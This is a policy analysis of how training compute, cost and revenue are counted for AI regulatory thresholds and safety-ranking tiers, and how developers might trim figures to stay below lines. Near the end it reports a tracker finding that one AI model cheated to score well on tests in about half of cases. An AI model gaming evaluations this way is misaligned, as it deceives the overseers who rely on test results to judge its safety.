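Imagine a developer that uses 0.7 × 10^25 FLOP for initial training, 0.2 × 10^25 to generate training data and 0.3 × 10^25 for later training, such as teaching the model to reason. The full total is:

(0.7 + 0.2 + 0.3) × 10^25 = 1.2 × 10^25

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the computing used to generate the data counts if the developer keeps the data private, which puts the model above the EU's upper threshold. If the data are publicly accessible, that computing doesn't count, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. The total is then exactly 10^25, and the same model would fall outside the law's presumption, which applies only above that figure.

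Outside experts gave the Commission different advice. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) would count computing that updates the model's parameters or produces training material tied to the model's current state. It would leave out computing used to generate ordinary data, public or private, because a developer can reuse that data for other models.

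| Counting rule | What it includes | Total, in 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 0.7 | 0.7 | no |
| Erben and colleagues | 0.7 + 0.3 | 1.0 | no |
| European Commission, data public | 0.7 + 0.3 | 1.0 | no |
| European Commission, data private | 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.3 | 1.2 | yes |
| Casper and colleagues | all three, plus any discarded runs | at least 1.2 | yes |

California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. It doesn't mention generated data, so a literal reading also gives 1.0. This omission doesn't change whether the model reaches California's threshold of 10^26, but it would for a model ten times the size.

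The Commission also has a narrower definition for models outside the systemic-risk class, which counts only computing that directly contributes to parameter updates. A company that reports a single "training compute" figure should therefore say which definition it used. Otherwise, one company's figure may be 20% higher than another's even when their models are identical.

### Work that a narrow count misses

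The first and broadest principle is to count all of a project's technical work. Casper and colleagues want to include work that only indirectly shaped the finished model, such as preparing data or training versions the developer later discarded.

Leaving out the compute used to generate data can distort a count far more than in the invented example. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the training would have understated the total by a factor of about 540. They would count the self-play because the moves depended on how well the program played at the time. Language models that learn from their own attempts at problems raise the same issue.

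Developers often generate much more data than they use. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count all 100. If the invented developer had kept a tenth of its data and counted only that tenth, its total would have fallen from 1.2 to 1.02.

Later training is easier to define, but lawmakers haven't always said whether it counts. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) found President Biden's executive order unclear on this point. They recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reaches 14.4% of that compute.

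Under a 15% cut-off, the invented model's later training would count because it is 43% of initial training. But a developer with 0.99 × 10^25 of initial training could add 0.14 × 10^25 and still report a total below 10^25. A small amount of later training can also have a large effect. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training worth about 2% of the original compute. This was one narrow test, but the Commission's simpler rule, which counts every parameter update, seems safer than a 15% cut-off.

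Developers can also save compute by reusing a model. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher, though it does count the compute used to generate private training data. Casper and colleagues would count the teacher's training too, unless the teacher was an open model from someone else.

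Pistillo and Villalobos instead suggest multiplying the student's figure by up to ten to account for the compute it saved. A student trained with 0.2 × 10^25 FLOP could then count as 2 × 10^25. They also suggest adjusting for a saving of 20–76% when a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again. An enlarged model that took 0.7 × 10^25 FLOP would count as between 0.9 × 10^25 and 2.9 × 10^25.

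These adjustments aim to reflect what a model can do, which is what a capability tier needs. But the numbers behind them are weak, since Pistillo and Villalobos say they come from experiments that weren't designed to measure savings. Counting the teacher's actual compute is more reliable, though it can overstate the resources used for a family of models. If one teacher took 0.9 and each of five students took 0.2, every student would count as 1.1, while the whole family took only 1.9.

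The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Later amendments moved the act closer to California's law, so this clause may not have survived.

Abandoned runs could change the total even more. If a developer trains three versions of a model with 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP each and releases the best, Casper and colleagues would count 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would probably count 0.4 × 10^25, because it exempts computing that helped only through lessons people learned from it. That exemption fits poorly with its rule on generated data, which counts rejected samples.

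The widest count would include all of a developer's research. That would have raised OpenAI's 2024 figure about tenfold, by Epoch AI's estimates. Casper and colleagues accept that some research will always be hard to assign to one model.

An earlier set of counting guidelines, published by the Frontier Model Forum in 2024, recommended leaving out discarded versions. Casper and colleagues call this a loophole. Both sides have some stake in the question. The Forum is funded by industry, and the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, employs Schreier and gave Casper and Bailey fellowships.

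On repeated calculations, the industry has the better argument. To save memory, a developer may have its chips discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again later. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, each parameter needs about 8 operations per token instead of 6, so a total of 0.7 × 10^25 operations becomes 0.93 × 10^25. The extra third adds nothing to the model's ability. The Commission and the Forum both exempt these repeated operations, though Casper and colleagues object to the Forum's exemption.

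None of these totals includes the compute a model uses to answer questions. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the optimal amount of compute per answer can usually cut training compute by a factor of about 100. They want regulators to take this into account, but a developer can't give a single figure for compute per answer, because users and customers often decide how long a model works on a problem.

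### Where a model begins and who made it

Most developers start from existing models or data. The second principle exempts open models and data that a developer gets free from others. Casper and colleagues argue that the compute used to create these resources may be unknown, and that anyone else could use them too.

A developer could exploit this exemption by openly releasing an unfinished model that took 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, adding another 0.3 × 10^25 and counting only the second part. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest counting a developer's own open releases from, for example, the six months before it started the new model. The developer would then have to count 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, unless it waited more than six months after the release to start the new model.

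Whether the exemption is right depends on what the tiers are for. A start-up that improves an open model hasn't spent what the original developer spent, so leaving out the original compute is fair if the tiers compare resources. But if they compare danger, leaving it out could wrongly exclude the start-up, whose model may be at least as capable as the original. The Commission includes the compute used to produce any existing weights (the trained values of the parameters) that a model starts from.

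It also adds together the compute of merged models, so two models that each took 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP count as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP once combined. Erben and colleagues point out that merging does not bring a matching gain in capability, so this rule may discourage a useful technique.

The one-third rule, which decides when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes its provider, leaves a gap near the EU's upper line:

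| | Original model | Modification | Combined compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent companies | 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.15 | the second company isn't a provider |
| Second company works for the first | 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.15 | one model, above the line |
| Two independent companies | 0.9 | 0.35 | 1.25 | the second company is a provider |

Compute is in units of 10^25 FLOP. In the first row, the modification is only 28% of the original, so neither company has a model that counts as more than 10^25 FLOP. In the second row, the companies do the same work, but the guidelines treat everything done on a provider's behalf as part of the same model. In the last row, the second company would presumably also have to count the original model's 0.9, since its model starts from those weights.

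The one-third rule is only a guide. The Commission has some room to depart from it because the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

A company that modifies a model may not know how much compute the original took to train. If it can't estimate the figure either, the Commission uses the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the limit is then a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is much stricter than the limit of 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, so companies that build on large models have a reason to want the original developers to publish their figures.

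California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed number instead. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a fine-tuned version of a covered model also counted as a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A fixed number is easier to apply, but training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute. The Commission chose a fraction so that modifiers of large and small models would face the same test.

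The rules for partnerships have to stop companies from splitting a project on paper. Casper and colleagues define a developer to include several legal entities in a formal partnership, so two partners that each contribute 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP to one model count as a single developer with a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission usually treats the coordinator of a consortium as the provider, though it may treat the consortium itself as the provider. Both approaches work best when there is a contract, because an informal understanding between two companies would be much harder to prove.

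### Should safety work count?

If all computing counts, a developer just below a threshold has a reason to do less safety work. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the developer has used 0.98 × 10^25 on a model, and training it to refuse criminal requests would take another 0.03 × 10^25. The developer could stay in the lower tier by skipping that training.

The third principle therefore exempts work done only to reduce risks to society. Casper and colleagues give the examples of filtering child sexual abuse material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests and testing it for national security risks. The exemption doesn't cover work that also makes the model more capable.

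A lot of training improves both safety and capability. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, may make it safer but also makes it more useful. In the invented model, a developer that relabelled two thirds of its later training as safety work would cut its total from 1.2 to 1.0, which is the threshold. Casper and colleagues would require an auditable explanation of why each exempt activity reduces risk without adding capability. An auditor could use these explanations to catch crude relabelling, but would often have to take the developer's word on what a particular training run was for.

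The Commission draws the boundary differently, exempting evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses) if they are purely diagnostic. Refusal training changes the model's parameters, so the Commission counts it whatever its purpose.

The Commission's version is harder to abuse, and it probably discourages little safety work. Erben and colleagues estimate that all supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took only about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. If safety training is a fraction of that, counting it would affect only developers very close to the threshold. This could change if developers start to use as much compute for safety training as they now use for reasoning training. Exempting testing, however, makes sense under either approach, because nobody gains from a rule that makes developers test less.

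### Estimates and itemised reports

The fourth principle allows reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available. A developer that pays to use another company's model, for example, won't know how much compute each answer took. Casper and colleagues compare this to how accountants estimate the fair value of an asset.

Every tolerance moves the line a little, though. The Commission's 30% tolerance applies to the reported number, so the lowest figure that fits a true total of 1.2 is:

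1.2 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.92

If a model's true total is 1.2 × 10^25, a report of 0.92 × 10^25 would be within the permitted error, even though the model is above the threshold. A provider that knew the true total couldn't honestly report the lower figure, because it has to use its best judgement, but it would be difficult to prove afterwards what the provider knew.

Providers can also choose how to estimate compute. A count based on chips and hours includes everything the chips did, while a count based on the model's size and data includes only the operations in the formula. For 23 models that Erben and colleagues compared, the results of the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Some of that difference may come from repeated calculations, such as those done to save memory.

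They would require both numbers and use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the size-based estimate is 0.9 and the chip-based one is 1.26, the result is:

√(0.9 × 1.26) ≈ 1.06

That puts the model above 10^25, whereas a provider free to pick one method could report 0.9 × 10^25. A regulator would also know where to look if the two numbers were far apart.

Erben and colleagues would let developers leave operations out of the detailed count if together they make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. A model with a true total of just under 1.25 × 10^25 could then appear to be at 10^25. They argue that this hardly matters when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. That is fair for most models, but the developers with an incentive to leave something out are those whose models are near a threshold.

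The fifth principle, itemised reporting, makes the others enforceable. A report on the invented model would list 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3 separately, with the method behind each figure and the reason for any exemption. Compilers could then recalculate every company's total under one rule, even if the companies had followed different ones. The Commission already expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainty, but the notification they send when a model crosses the threshold doesn't have to break the total down by activity.

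Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This would produce many false alarms, because models differ so much in how efficiently they use compute that unusually good performance is often due to efficiency rather than underreporting.

### Costs and revenue

A developer can also report a lower cost without using less computing. Suppose the threshold is $100 million, the level used in the final version of SB 1047, and a training project uses computing worth $120 million at market prices. An investor that also runs a cloud business might give the developer a 25% discount, which would cut the bill to $90 million. A developer that owns its chips might count only the electricity, perhaps $15 million.

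| What the developer reports | Cost | Above $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing at market price | $120 million | yes |
| Computing after a 25% discount | $90 million | no |
| Electricity for its own chips | $15 million | no |

Valuing computing at the market price would make all three comparable. Casper and colleagues suggest using market values when exact information is missing. But they define development to exclude buying hardware, so someone compiling the figures who followed that definition without the market-value rule could arrive at the $15 million figure.

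The definition also excludes staff costs. This is practical, since engineers often work on several models at once, but it treats the same work differently depending on who does it. If a developer pays a contractor $30 million for expert-written training examples, the payment counts as a purchase, whereas the salaries of its own employees writing the same examples would be excluded as labour.

The sixth principle is to set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and to put a developer in the upper tier if it exceeds either one. Human-written data are expensive but need almost no computing, and machine-generated data are the reverse, so a developer can lower one figure by raising the other. SB 1047's final version required a model to exceed both of its thresholds, so a developer could keep a model from being covered by staying under either one. Making one threshold sufficient prevents this,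 but it also wrongly includes more developers. For instance, a company that spends heavily on expert data for a weak model would be in the upper tier on cost alone.

Two thresholds also help when one figure is unreliable. For example, a developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much compute was used to produce them, but an auditor can check the invoice.

The seven principles don't cover revenue, although California's SB 53 uses it to identify large developers. Suppose a research company earns $300 million and a sister company that sells its chatbot earns $400 million. The research company alone is below the law's $500 million threshold, but SB 53 also counts affiliates' revenue, which brings the total to $700 million.

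That rule misses some cases because a business partner isn't necessarily an affiliate. If an independent cloud company sells $1 billion of access to a model and passes 20% to the developer, the developer may record only $200 million, which could be proper accounting. A compiler would need the $1 billion figure to measure how widely customers use the model, but the $200 million figure would be better for measuring what the developer can afford.

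### Rules that have to change

The seventh principle is to revise the rules regularly. Casper and colleagues suggest reviews every three or six months, and Erben and colleagues suggest two a year. A counting rule that lists techniques goes out of date as soon as developers invent new ones. Erben and colleagues admit that a year earlier they wouldn't have foreseen DeepSeek using about 20% of its R1 model's compute on post-training. Leaving out that share would reduce a total of 1.2 × 10^25 to 0.96 × 10^25.

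Frequent rule changes can hurt honest developers too. A developer might plan a model around a technique that doesn't count toward its total, and the rules might change to include it before the model is ready. Judging each model by the rules in force when its main training run began could prevent some of these problems, but companies' totals would then no longer be directly comparable.

The Commission has no fixed schedule for reviewing its guidelines and says it will do so when necessary. It's unclear whether it revised them in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July, dates guidelines on general-purpose models to 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another. The Commission published the original guidelines on 18 July 2025, so the second date may have the wrong year. Mayer Brown gives the same lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP and mentions no change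 in what counts.

### Has any AI developer done this?

Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, which reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. They call this figure misleadingly low because it didn't include R1, the stronger model that served as V3's teacher. DeepSeek did disclose in its report on V3 that the figure left out earlier research and experiments.

The omission also did nothing to keep V3 under the EU's upper line. DeepSeek gave figures of 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so the initial training took:

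6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

R1 is the same size as V3. If a fifth of R1's compute went to post-training, its total was about 4.1 × 10^24. Adding all of that to V3's compute gives 7.4 × 10^24, which is still below 10^25. DeepSeek had a commercial reason to advertise a low cost, and that explains the figure better than any wish to avoid regulation.

Some developers have stated that a model is below a threshold. The technical report on Apertus, an open model from Swiss public research institutions, puts it under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as Llama 3.1 70B. That is more than a third below the threshold, and a public research budget is enough to explain why the institutions stopped there. They did also have an incentive to stay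 below the threshold, because open models lose their exemptions above it.

Anthropic made a similar statement about the American line. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote in February 2025 that the company had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet wouldn't count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $30 million would buy about 4.3 × 10^25, so the two claims are consistent and suggest a model well above the European line. President Trump had revoked the federal reporting duty at 10^26 the month before, so staying below it avoided little, though a new export rule used the same number.

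DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training compute is far closer to 10^25, but one model could easily be that close by chance. The figure also excludes later training, which the Commission's rules count, so it doesn't show the total the company would report.

None of these cases shows deliberate trimming, but that is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the available data would miss most of it. Epoch AI often calculates compute from a model's size and training data, so a developer that left generated data out of its own compute total wouldn't change Epoch's estimate. Bunching just below a threshold in Epoch's data could reveal developers that trained smaller models, but not developers that left compute out of their totals. Kumar and Manning counted only two models above 10^26 in April 2025, so there were too few models around that line to look for bunching.

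The Commission's own records have a similar gap. A provider whose estimate is below the upper line has to keep monitoring its compute but doesn't have to send the figure to anyone. A developer that reshaped its total to stay below the line would never appear in the notifications, so the Commission would have to ask for the calculation or hear about it from an employee.

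## Which tier designs are fairer and harder to game?

A developer can leave some compute out of its total without being noticed, so the people who assign the tiers may want a measure that is harder to manipulate, or tier boundaries that give developers less to gain from manipulating it. Each option has drawbacks, and often it corrects one kind of misplacement but introduces another.

### What should the line measure?

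*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* divides thresholds into four kinds and gives an example of each from outside AI. It counts training compute as a cost.

| Kind of line | Example outside AI | Who it can wrongly leave out | Who it can wrongly include | When the figure is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (staff, revenue) | American rules on recording injuries, which partly exempt firms with up to 10 employees | a small company with a powerful model | a large company trying out AI | before training |
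| Cost (compute, money) | American air pollution permits, required from 100 or 250 tons a year | a developer that trains efficiently | a developer that trains wastefully | before training, as an estimate |
| Model (test results) | the limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | a developer that tests its model badly | a developer that tunes its model to the tests | after training |
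| Impact (number of users) | stricter EU rules for platforms with 45 million users a month | a developer that uses its model only internally | a developer of a popular but weak model | after release |

The group advises policymakers to start with a rule's purpose. For example, staff or revenue makes sense as the basis for a cutoff meant to protect start-ups, and test results for one meant to prevent misuse. For the same reason, a single cutoff may not suit a whole ranking. The AI Safety Index covers both everyday harms, where the number of users matters a lot, and catastrophic risks, where capability matters more.

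Outsiders also need to be able to check the figure that determines a developer's tier. The group mentions an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them. Many did nothing, and a policy like that may have little effect. Outsiders can repeat a test on a released model, but they may need access to a developer's computing records to check its training compute.

The group thinks generic developer thresholds, such as headcount, are currently a poor fit for AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by headcount, and DeepSeek was a small company when it built a very influential model. A big company in another industry could exceed a threshold because of its other business.

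The group also opposes using compute alone. It gives familiar reasons, such as better algorithms and the growing use of compute to answer questions, but adds that compute doesn't reflect how a developer releases a model or how widely people use it. The group finds tier lines based on risk tests or impact more promising. However, it isn't clear which tests are trustworthy enough, and the developer of an open model may not know how many people use it.

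### Sorting companies by spending or revenue

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers, not to particular models. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

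Supporters of sorting whole companies, rather than individual models, point out that some dangers don't come from any one model. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its security systems. Safety rankings already grade companies on practices like these, so company-level tiers fit them well.

A threshold that counts only AI spending addresses half of the California group's objection, because a big carmaker wouldn't reach it on size alone. It would still miss a small company that builds a strong model cheaply. A $1 billion threshold for computing spending alone would have missed Anthropic in 2023, when it spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier.

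A company could also divide its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious because there are so few developers. People compiling a ranking could add up the spending of companies under common control. But they can't require companies to disclose their accounts, and many private companies don't publish how much they spend on AI research.

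Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, prefer to sort developers by revenue. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups and would benefit from rules that exempt those companies. They argue that training costs can't separate small developers from large ones, because start-ups raise large sums to train models, whereas a company with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors.

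Appenzeller and Perault also show how much a cost figure depends on what it includes. DeepSeek made one of its small models by further training a Llama model on reasoning examples. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, but that all the related research at Meta and DeepSeek cost closer to $1 billion. Their case against compute lines is weaker, because their main example of an outdated line is a 2023 proposal to regulate models above 1 billion parameters, which is based on parameter count, not compute.

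*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues the opposite, that a high compute line automatically exempts smaller developers because the largest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The disagreement is partly about what counts as small. A start-up with $300 million from investors and no customers is small by revenue but could afford a training run above 10^26 FLOP.

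Revenue is a poor main threshold for a safety ranking because it would miss that start-up, as well as a developer that uses a powerful model only internally. It works better for deciding who can afford extra paperwork, as in California's SB 53, but the amount matters a great deal. Appenzeller and Perault cite proposals with revenue thresholds of $100 billion in Texas and $5 million in Colorado, and consider the Colorado figure too low to spare many start-ups.

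### Above either line, or above both?

Compilers can combine two measures, for example by setting thresholds of 10^26 FLOP for a developer's largest training run and $1 billion for its yearly AI spending. A developer with a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP and spending of $400 million is in the upper tier if exceeding either threshold is enough, but in the lower tier if it has to exceed both.

Requiring both thresholds also makes the upper tier much easier to leave. A company that spends $8 billion a year and plans a run of 1.1 × 10^26 could leave the tier by cutting that run by 9%. If meeting either threshold were enough to place it in the tier, it would also have to cut its spending by seven eighths.

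The two rules handle errors in opposite ways. Suppose a developer belongs below both lines, but each of its figures has a 10% chance of wrongly being above. If the errors are independent, the chance of false inclusion is:

either line: 1 − 0.9^2 = 19%

both lines: 0.1^2 = 1%

With the same error rates, a developer that belongs above both thresholds has a 1% chance of being wrongly excluded if passing either one is enough, and a 19% chance if it must pass both. These figures assume that the errors are independent, but real errors are less so because cost and compute usually rise together.

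Brundage and colleagues suggest a version of the "either" rule for audits, with one line for general capability and others for specific dangers. That would catch a biology model that does poorly on general tests. But each extra line would put more developers in the upper tier by mistake. With five lines and the same error rate, a developer that belongs below all of them would have a 41% chance of being put in the upper tier.

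An "either" rule is safer if the aim is to catch every dangerous developer, especially if developers can contest their placement. An "and" rule makes more sense if the extra demands are expensive and the people setting them worry most about the burden on small companies.

### How should compilers draw the line?

Once they have a measure, compilers can reduce sudden or arbitrary changes of tier in several ways.

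| Design | What it reduces | What it adds | Data it needs | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-relative line | false inclusion of developers that the leaders have left behind | false exclusion when one rival jumps ahead | current figures for the leaders | the AI Safety Index, roughly |
| Buffer zone | changes of tier due to small errors | different treatment of equal developers | each developer's current figure and previous tier | none of the AI rankings discussed here |
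| Look-back period | false exclusion after one small training run | false inclusion of developers that have withdrawn | several years of figures | NTI's facilities ranking, SB 53 |
| Retention of earlier members | companies disappearing after a weak year | companies that no longer meet the criteria | earlier membership lists | the AI Safety Index |
| Expert designation | both kinds of error | inconsistency and possible bias | detailed evidence on each developer | the EU's AI Act allows it |
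| No tiers | misplacement at a line | comparisons between very different developers | no figures for sorting | the AI Safety Index |

A tier line set relative to the frontier keeps the upper tier from growing every year, but it shouldn't depend on the leader's score alone. When Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra, a line 10 points below the leader rose from 152.5 to about 157. A line 5 points below the third-placed company in the same group would have stayed at 152.1, with the same seven companies above it, because Google DeepMind was third before and after.

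The drawback of a line based on third place is that if two companies pulled far ahead, their tier would still include every company close to third.

### A developer that keeps crossing the line

Suppose a developer's largest training run in each of four years is 1.3, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and the threshold between tiers is 10^26. The developer changes tier three times if the compilers use only each year's figure, but stays in the same tier if they use its highest figure from the last three years.

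| Year | Largest run, in 10^26 FLOP | Tier under a simple line | Highest of last three years | Tier with the look-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | upper | 1.3 | upper |
| 2 | 0.9 | lower | 1.3 | upper |
| 3 | 1.1 | upper | 1.3 | upper |
| 4 | 0.8 | lower | 1.1 | upper |

The look-back also makes trimming harder, because the developer has to stay under the line for three years instead of one. If it wants a run 1.1 times the line in the first year and wants to quadruple that each year, it has to cut the first year's run by 9% and the third year's by 94%.

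The drawback is that a developer that really withdraws stays in the upper tier for a while. If this one trains nothing after year 4, its run from year 3 keeps it there in year 5, and it leaves in year 6. That seems acceptable for a safety ranking, since the older models still exist and people may still be using them. It's less fair if the tier is meant to show who is competing at the frontier now. A three-year average would move the developer down sooner, in year 4, because its average that year is 0.93.

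A look-back can also prolong a mistake. An outside estimate that is twice the true figure could keep a company in the wrong tier for three years unless the compilers correct it. If the line moves with the frontier, each year's figure has to be compared with that year's line. Otherwise, a run that was well above the line at the time may no longer count a year later.

Existing look-back periods vary a lot. NTI's facilities ranking covers power reactors that shut down within the past five years. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording goes back one calendar year. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model above its threshold, with no obvious end date.

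With a buffer zone, a developer enters the upper tier at one figure and leaves at a lower one. If it enters above 1.0 × 10^26 and leaves only below 0.7 × 10^26, the developer in the example again stays in the upper tier for all four years. To leave from 1.1 × 10^26, a developer would need to cut its run by 36%, which Mertens and colleagues estimate would lower a test score of 50% to about 46%.

But two developers with identical runs of 0.9 × 10^26 could then be in different tiers because one used to do larger runs. This would be common if the buffer were wide enough to absorb the error in compute estimates. Epoch AI's best estimates can be off by a factor of 3 either way, so the buffer would have to extend from about 0.33 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^26, and within that range a developer's tier would depend entirely on its past runs.

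### Keeping earlier members

The AI Safety Index already keeps some companies that would otherwise drop out, such as DeepSeek. All seven companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2025 were still in the index a year later.

Without some rule like this, a company with bad grades could disappear from a ranking by releasing a weaker model. Readers also lose the chance to see it get worse. xAI's score fell from 1.23 in the 2025 edition to 0.65 in the 2026 one, and nobody would have seen the second number if the institute had dropped the company. (The institute changed some indicators in between, so the two scores aren't fully comparable.)

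Retention needs almost no data, but compilers should decide its length in advance. An extra edition granted to one company looks like a favour or a punishment, depending on the company's grade. A fixed rule, such as two more editions for everyone, would avoid that, but compilers would have to research companies that few readers still care about.

### Expert judgement, or no tiers at all

Experts can correct mistakes that a formula would miss. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk because of its reach, for example if it has at least 10,000 registered business users. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators with technical expertise could also quickly exempt companies that a threshold wrongly includes.

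Expert judgement is harder to game than a numerical threshold, because a developer that trims its training run to 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP gains nothing if the experts also look at everything else. But a company is less able to predict its tier, and it may suspect bias. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. That could disadvantage foreign firms if the reviewers don't know those firms' languages or legal systems well. The people compiling the tiers could reduce the problem by publishing their criteria first, giving a reason for each placement and letting the company reply.

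The other way to avoid a badly drawn tier boundary is to rank all developers in a single table, as the AI Safety Index does. No developer can then improve its rank by changing tier, but companies with very different models may be compared with each other.

A compromise is to phase in demands as compute rises. For example, compilers could give biological-weapons testing no weight at 10^25 FLOP and full weight at 10^27, with the weight rising steadily on a logarithmic scale. A developer at 10^26 would get half weight. Trimming a run from 1.1 × 10^26 to 10^26 would change the weight only from 0.52 to 0.50, so developers would have little reason to do it. However, companies' totals would be harder to explain, and compilers would need a usable compute estimate for every company, not just for those near a threshold.

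### What if a developer gives no figures?

All these designs need information that some developers won't provide, and cooperation is getting worse. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 30% of the companies contacted for the 2025 edition agreed to submit reports, down from 74% in 2024. In 2026, xAI failed to answer the AI Safety Index survey for the first time since the index began.

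In these two rankings, foreign companies were silent more often than small ones. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that reported for themselves, including two fairly small ones, AI21 Labs and Writer. Companies from outside the United States account for six of the ten cases of silence but only two of the twelve replies, so any penalty for silence falls mostly on foreign companies. The six cases involve only three companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, which were silent both times.

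The people compiling a comparison could put developers that don't respond to requests for information in the upper tier by default. This removes the advantage of hiding a large training run and gives lower-tier companies a reason to show that they belong there. But a small foreign company that never saw the request would face demands meant for the leaders, and a start-up that wants to look important might stay silent on purpose.

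Scoring a missing answer as zero is simple and puts strong pressure on companies to reply. It also treats a company with good but unpublished practices like one with none. This method doesn't work for assigning tiers, because a company that hides its compute would count as having used none.

Estimating is fairer but takes more work. Wan and colleagues researched six companies themselves, then used AI agents to look for anything they had missed. A team member checked each item the agents found. This method works less well for companies that publish little or publish in a language the team doesn't read.

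How information is collected can also affect scores. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports an average of 58 out of 100 when developers submitted their own reports, compared with 37 six months earlier, when researchers searched public sources. Some of the increase came from companies disclosing new information, and the later edition also covered 14 developers instead of 10. Still, a company probably scores lower when researchers assess it from public sources than when it reports for itself.

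Compilers can show the uncertainty by scoring unknown indicators twice, first as all failed and then as all satisfied. Suppose a company satisfies 35 of 100 indicators, fails 25, and gives no information on the other 40. Its score is somewhere from 35% to 75%. Counting the unknown indicators as failures gives 35%, and leaving them out gives 35 ÷ 60, or 58%. Publishing the range is more honest than publishing either number, though a range of 40 points is too wide to rank the company with much confidence.

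Independent tests can fill some of the gaps. The start-up Gray Swan runs a tracker with 17 tests of how models behave, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. It found that xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated to score well in 50.9% of cases, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan could measure this without xAI answering a survey, but such tests can't show how a company treats whistleblowers or what it has built and not released.

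The fairest approach is probably to estimate each company's training compute and presume it belongs in the upper tier only when the estimate leaves doubt. Sarvam-1 took about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Even if that were too low by a factor of 31, Epoch AI's widest margin, the model would be well below the 10^25 threshold, so Sarvam AI wouldn't need to reply to the compilers. If a company's estimated range includes the threshold, the compilers could place it in the upper tier, mark the placement as presumed, and move it down once an auditor confirms that its largest run was below the threshold. The company wouldn't have to reveal the exact figure, but it would have to pay the auditor. That is harder for a small company, so the compilers might accept a cloud provider's statement instead.

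### What a ranking's publisher could do now

A publisher could start by stating what its tiers are for, even if it hasn't settled which line is best. NTI makes its purpose clear by using separate indicators for countries with and without material to guard. The Future of Life Institute explains which companies it wants to cover and links to an archived copy of the leaderboard it used, so readers can check the selection.

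The publisher could then give the figure behind each developer's placement, with a range. Epoch AI publishes figures with ranges for both compute and capability, but the AI Safety Index doesn't put such a figure beside each company's grade. A publisher that relies on Epoch AI's numbers could add them with almost no extra work. It would have to say which counting rule the numbers follow, since they may not match what a company reports to a regulator.

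A tier list should visibly mark borderline companies. The institute did this once, when it explained why it kept DeepSeek. A general rule would be to mark any company whose range crosses the cutoff. With a cutoff 10 points below the leader in Epoch AI's September data, that rule would have covered Z.ai.

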